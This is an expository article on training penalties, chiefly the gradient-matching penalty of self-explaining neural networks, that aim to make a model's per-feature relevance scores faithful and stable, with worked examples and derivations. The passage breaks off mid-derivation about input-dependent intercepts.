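# Training penalties that make a model's own feature-relevance scores faithful and stable

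## What does it mean for a model to output its own relevance scores?

A neural network normally turns an input into a prediction without showing which parts of the input mattered. For each input, a self-explaining model first produces one number per feature, called the feature's relevance score, and then computes the prediction from the scores and the feature values. A doctor or a loan officer can read the scores next to the prediction, and the scores are supposed to show what drove it. But they can misdescribe the model that produced them, or change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. In a line of research that took off in 2018, researchers have tried to prevent both problems by changing how the network trains.

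### From fixed coefficients to scores

The simplest self-explaining model is much older than neural networks. Linear regression predicts

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

where the x's are the features, the θ's are coefficients that training fixes once and for all, and θ₀ is the intercept, the prediction when every feature is zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons for calling this model interpretable. Its features are things that somebody observed or measured, such as age or blood pressure. Each coefficient puts a size and a sign on the effect of its feature. And the terms simply add up, so the effect of one feature never gets mixed with the effect of another.

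The price is rigidity. Age gets the same coefficient for a patient of 20 and a patient of 80, whatever else is true of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore keep the sum and let the coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx

Here θ(x) is the list of scores that a neural network outputs for the input x, and θ(x)ᵀx is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its score. The model can also include an intercept, written θ₀(x) if it depends on the input. Statisticians had a version of this model decades ago. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) connects it to varying-coefficient models, in which each coefficient changes smoothly with some other variable. In the neural version, the coefficients depend on the features themselves.

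One more step makes the model usable on images, where a single pixel means very little. The model first computes more meaningful features h(x) from the raw input, for example the presence of a diagonal stroke, and scores those:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

For a table of patient data h(x) can just be x.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the target x₁ + 3x₂ and the input (2, 4). Suppose the network outputs the scores 1 and 3 and an intercept of zero.

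| | Feature value | Relevance score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First feature | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second feature | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Intercept | | | 0 |
| Prediction | | | 14 |

A feature's contribution is its score times its value, θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), and the contributions plus the intercept equal the prediction. Scores and contributions are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. With a less regular target, the network might output the scores 1 and 1.5 at the input (2, 10). The second feature's score has halved, but its contribution has risen from 12 to 15. A score is supposed to work like a slope, giving the change in output per unit of the feature. The contribution is the amount the feature adds to the output, measured from a baseline of zero.

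For classification, the network outputs one set of scores per class. Each set produces its own sum, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. The scores explain a class's sum rather than its probability.

### Two designs and their uses

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their design a self-explaining neural network (SENN). One part computes the features h(x), a usually larger network computes the scores θ(x), and a final part combines them, in the simplest case by summing the features weighted by their scores. Their formal definition of "self-explaining" also requires that the features be few and understandable and that the scores vary slowly from one input to the next. Without that last requirement, they write, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network.

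*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) introduces the interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN), which uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model, to generate a separate linear model for every row of a table. IMN scores the original columns directly, and so does SENN when h(x) = x, which is how Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran it on their own tabular data, although the IMN paper presents this as a departure from SENN. The main difference is that IMN, unlike SENN, is trained without a term that makes the scores vary slowly or ties them to the model's behaviour.

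Kadra and colleagues use the contribution as their explanation because it equals the drop in the sum when the feature is set to zero and the generated weights are held fixed. In a running model, setting the feature to zero would also change the weights, since the hypernetwork computes them from the same features, so the sum could change by a different amount.

Both designs are best suited to tabular data. The SENN experiments covered standard benchmark tables and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal reoffending risk scores, along with handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Kadra and colleagues used 35 classification tables with up to 539,383 rows. In *CoxSE*, Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024) applied SENN to survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Their model computes a patient's log-risk as a sum of scores times features, and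 one of their datasets is a US cancer registry with 458,117 patients. In *ECG-IMN*, Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026) extended IMN to electrocardiograms. A ten-second recording with 12 leads and 500 samples a second gets 60,000 weights, too many to read one by one, so they add up the contributions over short time windows.

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) uses a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to, in a simulator with three phones and three stations. Each phone receives 13 numbers, including signal strengths and station loads, and each decision comes with a relevance score and a contribution for every number. In one example, a phone drops a station despite its strong signal. The paper interprets the scores as pointing to a better alternative, but calls that interpretation hypothetical.

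### Explanations computed afterwards

Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure, rather than the network itself, computes the scores after the model is trained. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

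*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's output, so additivity does not set self-explaining models apart. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is a contribution in the sense above, except that it is measured from the feature's average instead of from zero.

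A SENN uses its relevance scores θ(x) to compute its prediction, so it can't predict without them, whereas a model explained by LIME or SHAP makes the same predictions with or without the explanation. A self-explaining model also produces its scores in the same pass as the prediction, while Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

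The main complaint, however, was that explanations could differ greatly between nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested this in a companion study, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP explanations were steady when the model was linear but varied a lot between neighbouring points when it was a small neural network. On handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the predicted probability but visibly changed the explanations, in some cases dramatically. They also searched for the worst case on a photograph of a dog, using a gradient-based explanation method. The altered photo looked the same and the probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation was very different. A worst-case search exaggerates the everyday problem, but the digit explanations also changed under plain random noise.

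This matters because people apply an explanation to more than the case it was given for. If a bank tells an applicant that income was decisive, the applicant will assume that it would also be decisive for someone who earns slightly more. That assumption is unjustified if the explanation holds only for the applicant's exact inputs.

Later work has found further instability. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data, froze it, and repeatedly explained its predictions for the same 120 people using LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on random sampling, so the numbers differed from run to run, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of a coarse bin. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the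 same predicted class while their SHAP value for age moved well beyond the noise. The ranking of the features hardly changed. As Patel points out, rounding does change the model's input, so part of the movement may be legitimate. Different methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

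A self-explaining model avoids some of these problems because it produces only one set of scores for each input, and the same input always gets the same scores. But nothing in the formula f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) stops the scores from changing sharply between neighbouring inputs.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which the scores describe how the model's output depends on the features. A self-explaining model's scores are not automatically faithful, though some authors write as if they were. Thambawita and colleagues, for example, call their heart-recording scores "faithful by design" because the model computes its output as weights times signal plus an intercept. This formula guarantees that the sum is right, but not that raising the signal at some moment by one unit changes the output by the weight at that moment. In the worked example, scores of 7 and 0 would also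 have given 14. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, make the general point that a separate structure for contributions does not by itself make the contributions meaningful.

Stability is the degree to which similar inputs receive similar scores. A model can be stable without being faithful. For example, a network could score every feature zero for every input and make its predictions entirely with the intercept θ₀(x). Its scores would never change, but they would not show which features affect the prediction.

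Scores that are faithful but unstable are harder to judge. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that responds to background noise, and to different noise in different pictures. Faithful scores for this model would have to be unstable. They think that is probably fine for someone debugging the model, who wants to see the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the object in the picture needs scores that cover only what the model uses consistently.

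To train for either property, we need to measure it numerically, using tools from calculus. The first is the gradient. If we change one input slightly while holding the others fixed, and divide the change in the output by the change in the input, the ratio approaches a partial derivative as the change in the input shrinks. The input gradient is the list of these partial derivatives for all inputs. In linear regression, it equals the list of coefficients at every point, so the faithfulness of those coefficients is not in question. In a self-explaining model, the scores and the gradient are separate quantities and can differ.

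When the model scores computed features h(x) instead of raw inputs, its scores cannot be compared directly with the slopes of its output with respect to those inputs. The Jacobian of h, a table of the partial derivatives of every feature with respect to every input, converts the scores into slopes. If a feature is the average brightness of four pixels, its entry for each pixel is 1/4, so a score of 8 on the feature corresponds to a slope of 2 on each pixel. When h(x) = x, the Jacobian leaves the scores unchanged.

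For stability the relevant quantity is a Lipschitz constant, a ceiling on how fast something can change. Suppose the features move from (2, 4) to (2, 4.1) and the scores from (1, 3) to (1, 3.2). The scores moved by 0.2 and the features by 0.1, a ratio of 2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that around each input x₀ there be some number L that this ratio never exceeds:

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x close to x₀

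The double bars denote the length of a vector. The condition applies only to nearby inputs because two very different patients need not get similar scores. Nobody knows L in practice, so researchers search near an input for the largest ratio they can find and report it as a local Lipschitz estimate. This estimate is zero for linear regression.

What remains is to make the network care about any of this. Training adjusts a network's parameters to make a loss small, and ordinarily the loss measures only prediction error. A training penalty is an extra term that is large when the network has some unwanted property:

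loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The weight λ sets how much prediction error to accept in exchange for a smaller penalty. IMN penalises the total size of the scores, which pushes many of them towards zero. SENN uses a gradient-matching penalty, which grows with the distance between the scores and the input gradient, after using the Jacobian to make the two comparable. Hammer and colleagues instead add a neighbourhood penalty to IMN. It applies the linear model that the network generated for one input to nearby points, and penalises any difference between the result and the network's own prediction at those points.

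## How does a penalty on the input gradient make the scores faithful?

Training on prediction error alone does not push a network toward faithful scores, because the error depends only on the sum of the contributions, and many different sets of scores add up to the same prediction. The gradient-matching penalty rules out most of these sets by penalizing differences between the scores and the slopes of the model's output.

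### Many scores, one prediction

In the earlier example, with the target x₁ + 3x₂ and the input (2, 4), the model has to output 14. If the intercept is zero, any two scores that satisfy

2θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 14

are good enough. The scores (1, 3) satisfy it, and so do (7, 0), (0, 3.5) and (−3, 5). With 20 features there would still be only one equation, now with 20 unknowns.

For linear regression, more data would solve the problem. The coefficients are the same for every row of the table, so a second row, say (2, 5) with the target 17, adds a second equation, and only (1, 3) satisfies both. But a self-explaining model outputs new scores for the second row, so every new equation brings new unknowns with it. Hammer and colleagues give a formula that gets every row right with misleading scores:

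θ₁(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂) / x₁ and θ₂(x) = 0

At (2, 4) the scores are 7 and 0, and at (2, 5) they are 8.5 and 0. The prediction is exactly right wherever x₁ isn't zero. Someone reading these scores would conclude that the second feature has no effect, but if x₂ rises from 4 to 4.1, the output rises from 14 to 14.3. If x₁ rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by only 0.1, not the 0.7 that a score of 7 implies.

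Hammer and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty in IMN makes matters worse because it pushes the network to collapse onto a single feature. The penalty is L1, so it is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the scores. Their argument seems right, but their example doesn't quite show it. The sum is 7 for (7, 0) and only 4 for (1, 3), so the L1 penalty is lower for the true scores. It is lower still for (0, 3.5). For a given prediction, the L1 penalty is smallest when only the feature with the largest absolute value has a nonzero score, since that feature needs the smallest score. The penalty therefore favours a collapse onto the second feature in this example, not the first.

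Real networks do sometimes collapse. Hammer and colleagues trained an IMN on 2,000 points from the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with a little noise. Its test error was 0.0115, and the best achievable was 0.01. At one arbitrarily chosen test point, the slopes of the true function are 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's scores were −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly the whole prediction came from the intercept. This fits the argument that a network relies on the features that are easiest to use, because the intercept works like a feature whose value is always 1, while the two real features at this point were −0.095 and −0.333. A larger type of network gave scores of 0.488 and 0.702, which are too low but far from collapsed, although it predicted less accurately. One point per network can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a low test error is no evidence of faithful scores.

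### From the chain rule to the penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the scores to act as slopes near each input, as the coefficients of linear regression do everywhere. They derive their penalty by working out what would be true if the scores were constant.

Write z for the list of features h(x). With constant scores the output would be θᵀz, and its gradient with respect to the features would simply be the list of scores:

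∇_z f = θ

The scores of a real self-explaining model vary, so the most we can ask is that this holds approximately at each point:

θ(x) ≈ ∇_z f

When a network computes the features, this condition is hard to enforce directly. To measure the slope with respect to one feature, we would have to change that feature and leave the others alone. But we only control the raw input, and changing one pixel may change several features at once. What we can compute is the gradient with respect to the raw input, and the chain rule connects the two:

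∇_x f = ∇_z f · J_h(x)

Here J_h(x) is the Jacobian of the features. If we now put the scores in the place of ∇_z f, we get a condition in which every term is computable:

∇_x f(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)

The penalty is the length of the difference between the two sides:

L_θ = ‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

When the features are the raw inputs, the Jacobian is the identity and the penalty becomes ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, the distance between the input gradient and the scores.

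Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the condition a proxy because it compares slopes over raw inputs, not over features. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an image has two pixels and the only feature is their average brightness, with a score of 8, which implies a slope of 4 on each pixel. If the actual gradient is (4, 4), the penalty is zero. If it is (5, 3), no score can bring the penalty to zero, because the output is more sensitive to the first pixel while the feature weights both equally. In this case the penalty discourages the model from using the input in ways that bypass its features, which is probably good. A drawback is that when a model has two identical features, the scores (5, 0) and (0, 5) imply the same slopes and so get the same penalty.

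The full training loss, averaged over the training examples, is

L_y(f(x), y) + λ‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

where L_y is the prediction error. If the model also learns its features, the loss gets a third term, ξL_h(x, x̂), which is large when a second network cannot reconstruct the input from the features. (x̂ is the reconstruction and ξ its weight.)

The weight λ varies a lot between experiments. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried values up to 1 on handwritten digits, and they illustrate the effect of the penalty with a model trained at 0.0002. Nowosadko and colleagues, whose phone-network model scores raw inputs, used 0.001 for their main comparison. These values are hard to compare because the size of the penalty depends on the units of the features. Measuring a feature in grams instead of kilograms divides its slope, its score and its part of the penalty by 1,000, but the prediction error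 stays the same.

### What the penalty measures

Hammer and colleagues write the penalty in squared form, which is easier to evaluate by hand. For raw features it is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the corresponding slope:

Σ (θⱼ(x) − ∂f/∂xⱼ)²

The collapsed network in the example still computes the correct function x₁ + 3x₂, so the gradient of its output is (1, 3) at every point, whatever its scores are. At (2, 4), the squared penalty is (7 − 1)² + (0 − 3)² = 45 for the scores (7, 0) and zero for the scores (1, 3).

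| Scores at (2, 4) | Prediction | Sum of absolute scores | Squared gradient-matching penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3) | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 3.5) | 14 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| (7, 0) | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The middle row matters for a model like IMN that also has an L1 penalty. The scores in that row give the first feature no effect, which is as wrong as (7, 0) giving the second feature no effect, but their gradient-matching penalty is only 1.25. If we add the two penalties with equal weights and keep the prediction at 14, the best scores at this point are 0.8 and 3.1. A larger weight on the gradient term moves them closer to 1 and 3, but they reach those values only without the L1 penalty.

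There is a second way to write the gradient-matching penalty, which shows more directly what it punishes.

The output is a sum of products, f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), and the product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

The first sum is the same thing as θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), the term that the penalty subtracts. Only the second sum remains:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖ = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖

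When the input changes a little, the output changes for two reasons. The features change, and the scores that multiply them change too. A person who reads the scores as slopes only takes the first change into account. The penalty is the size of the second, so it is large when the model gets much of its response to the input by adjusting its scores. (An intercept that depends on the input adds its own gradient to the sum.)

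We can check this on the collapsed network. Its first score is 1 + 3x₂/x₁, which has the gradient (−3, 1.5) at (2, 4). Multiplying this by the feature value 2 gives (−6, 3), whose squared length is 36 + 9 = 45, as before. The second score is always zero, so it adds nothing.

The rewritten form also shows that a small penalty does not guarantee steady scores, since the terms of the sum can cancel and a feature with the value zero drops out of it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the penalty mainly to make scores stable, but it directly measures whether the scores agree with the slopes.

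The penalty compares the scores with the model's slopes, which may differ from the true ones. For example, a network might output the scores (7, 0) for every input. It then computes the function 7x₁, whose gradient is (7, 0), so the penalty is zero, and its prediction at (2, 4) is correct. The scores are faithful to the model, but the model is wrong. The prediction error on other rows rules it out, since at (2, 5) it still predicts 14 when the target is 17. A good fit to many nearby points forces the model's slopes towards the true ones, and the penalty then forces the scores towards the slopes. Where data are sparse, training can also lower the penalty by changing the function until its slopes match the scores.

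### One training step

With the penalty in the loss, a training step goes as follows.

1. The network computes the scores and the features, multiplies them and adds up the products. This forward pass gives the prediction f(x).
2. A first backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and gives the gradient ∇f(x). The software keeps a record of how it computed this gradient.
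3. The program subtracts θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) from the gradient, takes the length of the result, multiplies it by λ and adds the prediction error.
4. A second backward pass runs from this loss to the network's parameters. Since the loss contains a gradient, the pass goes back through the first backward pass as well as through the forward pass.
5. The optimiser changes each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Adam, a standard optimiser, with an initial learning rate of 0.0002.

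The fourth step is double backpropagation, which we can illustrate with a model that has one parameter w and one feature x. The score is θ(x) = wx, so the output is f(x) = θ(x)x = wx². With w = 3 and x = 2, the score is 6 and the slope of the output with respect to x is 2wx = 12. The gap between slope and score is 6, so the squared penalty is 36. To update w, we need the derivative of this penalty with respect to w. The gap is 2wx − wx = wx, so the penalty is w²x² and its derivative is 2wx² = 24. This calculation involves differentiating the output with respect to x to get the slope, and then differentiating the slope with respect to w. On its own, the penalty pulls w towards zero, where the score no longer changes with the input.

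The penalty can also guide the training of networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its input gradient is constant within each piece. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows that this gradient still depends on the network's weights, which training can change, though not on its biases (the constants that each unit adds). The gradient jumps where two pieces meet, but Etmann argues that this is a minor problem in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples, which smooths out the jumps.

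Etmann also counts the linear operations in each training step, such as matrix multiplications, which take up most of the computing time. For a network with L layers, a normal step needs 2L − 1 of these, and a step with a penalty on the gradient of one output needs 5L − 2. With ten layers, that is 48 operations instead of 19. The penalty adds this many because the second backward pass has to go through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, which together act like one network of twice the depth. These counts are for a plain layered network, so they give only a rough idea of the computation a SENN needs.

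A classifier takes more computation because each class has its own output and gradient. If the penalty covers all of them, the extra passes repeat for each class. Etmann's formula gives 309 operations for ten layers and ten classes, about 16 times the normal number.

Double backpropagation also uses more memory. Ordinary training stores each layer's result until the backward pass has used it, while double backpropagation must also store the results of the first backward pass. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about a related penalty, on the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. In its experiments on a common family of image networks, double backpropagation took more than twice as long as an approximation that avoids it.

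Differentiating gradients can take a lot of time and memory in large models. *GradMem* (2026) describes a language model that writes a text into its memory by gradient descent, so training it, like training with a gradient penalty, requires differentiating gradients. On texts of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), the backward computation took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 gigabytes. A custom implementation reduced this to about 600 milliseconds and 30 gigabytes.

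Hammer and colleagues reject the exact penalty partly because, they write, it drastically increases memory use and computation for large tables with many features. This looks overstated for a model with one output. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all features, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of features, although the layers may get larger. The number of classes is the bigger concern. They also object that the exact gradient of a flexible network can fluctuate from point to point and pick up noise instead of the broader trend. That objection would hold however little computation the penalty needed. They compare predictions at nearby points instead.

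Differentiating a gradient is routine in some fields. Chemists and physicists train networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy, so training on known forces means training the network's gradient. *TrimSO(2)* (2026) divides the work into the same forward, backward and double-backward stages, and *DPA4* (2026) describes how the software keeps the record of the first derivative so that the second pass can compute gradients with respect to the parameters.

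Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalised the squared length of the loss gradient so that small, deliberate changes to a picture would not fool an image classifier. To avoid double backpropagation, they approximated the gradient's length. They first compute the gradient's direction and treat it as fixed, then move the input a small step in that direction and divide the change in the loss by the length of the step. Training on this approximation takes two ordinary backward passes. It was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on networks for small colour photographs. Training on the photographs still took about 5.2 hours, compared with 2.1 hours without the penalty.

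The same trick should work for matching the scores to the gradient, if the step is taken in the direction of the gradient minus the scores. If d is the unit vector in that direction and s is the length of the step, then (f(x + sd) − f(x))/s approximates the slope of the output along d. For raw features, the scores imply a slope of θ(x)ᵀd. Subtracting this from the approximated slope gives approximately the length of the difference between the gradient and the scores.

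### Earlier gradient penalties

Penalties on input gradients are much older than self-explaining networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output. In Etmann's notation, their loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇_x ℓ(f(x), y)‖²

where ℓ is the prediction error. The penalty makes the gradient small, and no scores appear in it. It therefore can't solve the problem of the collapsed network. With the scores (7, 0) and with the scores (1, 3), the model computes the same function, so any penalty that depends only on the function and its slopes is the same for both. The squared length of the output's gradient, for example, is 1² + 3² = 10 in either case.

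Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the idea into a way of correcting a model's reasons. A person marks the features that should not matter for a given example, and the penalty applies only to those:

λ₁ Σ (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ log p_k)²

A_d is 1 if the person marked feature d and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The outer sum runs over features and the inner sum over classes. If the person marks every feature, the penalty shrinks all the slopes, much as Drucker and Le Cun's method does.

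In one test, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. Penalising the gradient on the squares prevented this drop in accuracy. In another test, they made small images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule unless the corners were marked as irrelevant, in which case they learned the top-row rule.

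Ross and colleagues also considered making the slopes large for relevant features, but decided against it, partly because nobody knows in advance how large the slopes should be. A self-explaining model avoids this problem because its own scores give the target size of each slope.

Training a gradient towards a given value also has a history. At the end of the 1990s, Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, showed how to minimise

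½‖Jᵀu − a‖²

where J is the Jacobian of the model's outputs, u selects an output or a combination of outputs, and a is a list of target slopes. If u selects one output and a is the list of scores, this is half the squared gradient-matching penalty for raw features. Their method takes a forward and a backward pass, followed by a second pair of passes that cost nearly the same, and it stores one extra number for every number in the original computation. They list Drucker and Le Cun's method as a special case.

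Flake and Pearlmutter trained a network with ten hidden units on 100 points, giving it only the slopes of a wavy function and never the function's values. After about 100 iterations, the network matched the slopes very well but the function itself poorly. The target slopes were fixed numbers, whereas the target in a SENN is the network's own output, which changes with every training step.

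## Does matching the gradient also make the scores stable?

The gradient-matching penalty compares the scores at an input only with the slopes at that same input. Yet Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced it mainly to stop the scores from changing sharply between neighbouring inputs. Whether it can do that depends mostly on the intercept, which their formulas leave out.

### What the definition of stability requires

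Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require the scores to be locally difference-bounded by the features, which means that near each input the scores change at most L times as much as the features. They decided against a stricter version, with a single L for every pair of inputs, because real data often lie on irregular shapes, where one L for the whole space might be too restrictive. In the local version, both L and the distance δ within which it applies may differ from one input to the next.

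This freedom makes the condition very weak when the features are the raw inputs. Within any small region, an ordinary neural network has a maximum slope, so its scores satisfy the condition with or without a penalty. Even a score that rises by a million per unit of the feature satisfies it with L = 1,000,000. People who read the scores need L to be small over a distance that matters to them, which the definition does not require.

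The condition is stricter when the model computes its features, because two neighbouring inputs with identical features must then get identical scores. For example, a model with two inputs could have the single feature h(x) = x₁ and the score θ(x) = x₂. Changing x₂ changes the score but not the feature, so no L satisfies the condition. The penalty does detect this violation. The output x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁) and the score times the Jacobian is (x₂, 0), so the penalty is |x₁|.

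For raw features, then, the interesting question is whether a zero penalty keeps L small. The rest of the argument assumes h(x) = x.

### Without an intercept

Suppose the penalty is zero at every input. The scores then equal the gradient, θ(x) = ∇f(x), and since the output is θ(x)ᵀx, it follows that

f(x) = xᵀ∇f(x)

This is a strong restriction on f, as we can see from its output g(t) = f(tx) along the straight line from the origin through a fixed input x.

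1. By the chain rule, g′(t) = xᵀ∇f(tx).
2. The restriction at the point tx is f(tx) = (tx)ᵀ∇f(tx), which is the same as g(t) = t g′(t).
3. The derivative of g(t)/t is (t g′(t) − g(t))/t², which is therefore zero.
4. So g(t)/t is constant, and f(tx) = t f(x) for every t > 0.

Doubling all the features must double the output. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree 1, and Euler's theorem links this property to the gradient.

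A homogeneous function can be nonlinear. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) build such networks in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* by removing the bias from every layer of a standard design, and report a surprisingly small loss of accuracy in the two applications they tried. If we use such a network's gradient as its scores, the contributions add up to the output and the penalty is zero wherever the gradient exists.

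A ReLU network without biases can still have unstable scores. For example, it can compute max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features. The slopes, which serve as the scores, are (1, 0) at (5, 4.99) and (0, 1) at (4.99, 5). Each score changes by 1 when each feature moves by only 0.01, so the ratio of score change to feature change is 100. This ratio grows without limit as the points get closer to the tie, so the scores are not even locally difference-bounded at the tie. *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019), which penalises the gradients of such networks so that they rely on few inputs, compares these gradients to the weights of a linear model. Both give the output when multiplied by the features and summed, but the gradients, unlike a linear model's weights, can change abruptly between nearby inputs.

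A SENN is in a different position because a separate network outputs its scores, and ordinary networks are continuous, so the scores can't jump. This turns out to matter a lot. Since f(tx) = t f(x), and f(tx) is also θ(tx)ᵀ(tx), dividing by t gives

f(x) = θ(tx)ᵀx for every t > 0

If t shrinks to zero, tx approaches the origin and θ(tx) approaches θ(0). The left side doesn't change, so

f(x) = θ(0)ᵀx

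This is linear regression with fixed coefficients θ(0). Its gradient is θ(0) everywhere, and because the penalty is zero, the scores are θ(0) everywhere too. So without an intercept, a zero penalty makes a SENN's scores constant, and therefore stable, but the model is then no more flexible than linear regression.

The argument holds only if the penalty is zero all the way to the origin. Training evaluates the penalty only at the training examples, and for features such as age and blood pressure, those are far from zero. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled their benchmark tables so that every feature averaged zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

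### The smallest possible mismatch

Real models don't reach a penalty of zero, and we can work out how close a given function allows them to get. Without an intercept, θ(x)ᵀx = f(x), so

xᵀ(∇f(x) − θ(x)) = xᵀ∇f(x) − f(x)

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the left side is at most ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives a lower bound on the penalty:

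‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ ≥ |xᵀ∇f(x) − f(x)| / ‖x‖

The right side depends only on the function, so no choice of scores can get below it.

The simplest interaction between two features is f(x) = x₁x₂. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so xᵀ∇f = 2x₁x₂, and the bound is |x₁x₂|/‖x‖. At (3, 4), the output is 12, the gradient is (4, 3), and the bound is 12/5 = 2.4. If we used the gradient as the scores, each feature's contribution would be 12, and the sum would be twice the output, because each contribution includes the whole interaction. The scores closest to the gradient whose contributions still sum to the output are 2.56 and 1.08, and their mismatch with the gradient equals the bound. Splitting the interaction equally gives scores of 2 and 1.5 and a mismatch of 2.5.

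A constant offset can also make the score differ from the gradient. For f(x) = x + 5 with a single feature, the gradient is always 1, but at x = 2 the score has to be 3.5 for the output to be 7. The gap is larger closer to zero. At x = 0.1, the score has to be 51.

The bound also works in reverse. If the mismatch is at most ε everywhere, then |xᵀ∇f − f| ≤ ε‖x‖, and repeating the calculation along a line from the origin gives

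|f(2x) − 2f(x)| ≤ 1.39 ε‖x‖

where 1.39 is 2 ln 2. A penalty that is small everywhere therefore keeps the model close to proportional scaling. If the true function has strong interactions, a larger λ must eventually cost accuracy in a SENN without an intercept.

### With an intercept that depends on the input

It isn't obvious which kind of intercept a SENN has. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression with an intercept, then note that they omit it when they let the coefficients vary, and their formal definition has no separate term for it. Ji and colleagues write the general model with a constant intercept, so f minus the constant must scale in proportion to x, and everything above still applies to that difference. Hammer and colleagues, describing IMN, let the intercept depend on the input like any other weight. A SENN's intercept can also vary with the input if one of its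 features is always 1. The Jacobian of a constant feature is zero, so the penalty doesn't compare that feature's score with any slope.

With an intercept of this kind, the restriction on f disappears. For any smooth function f, choose

θ(x) = ∇f(x) and θ₀(x) = f(x) − xᵀ∇f(x)

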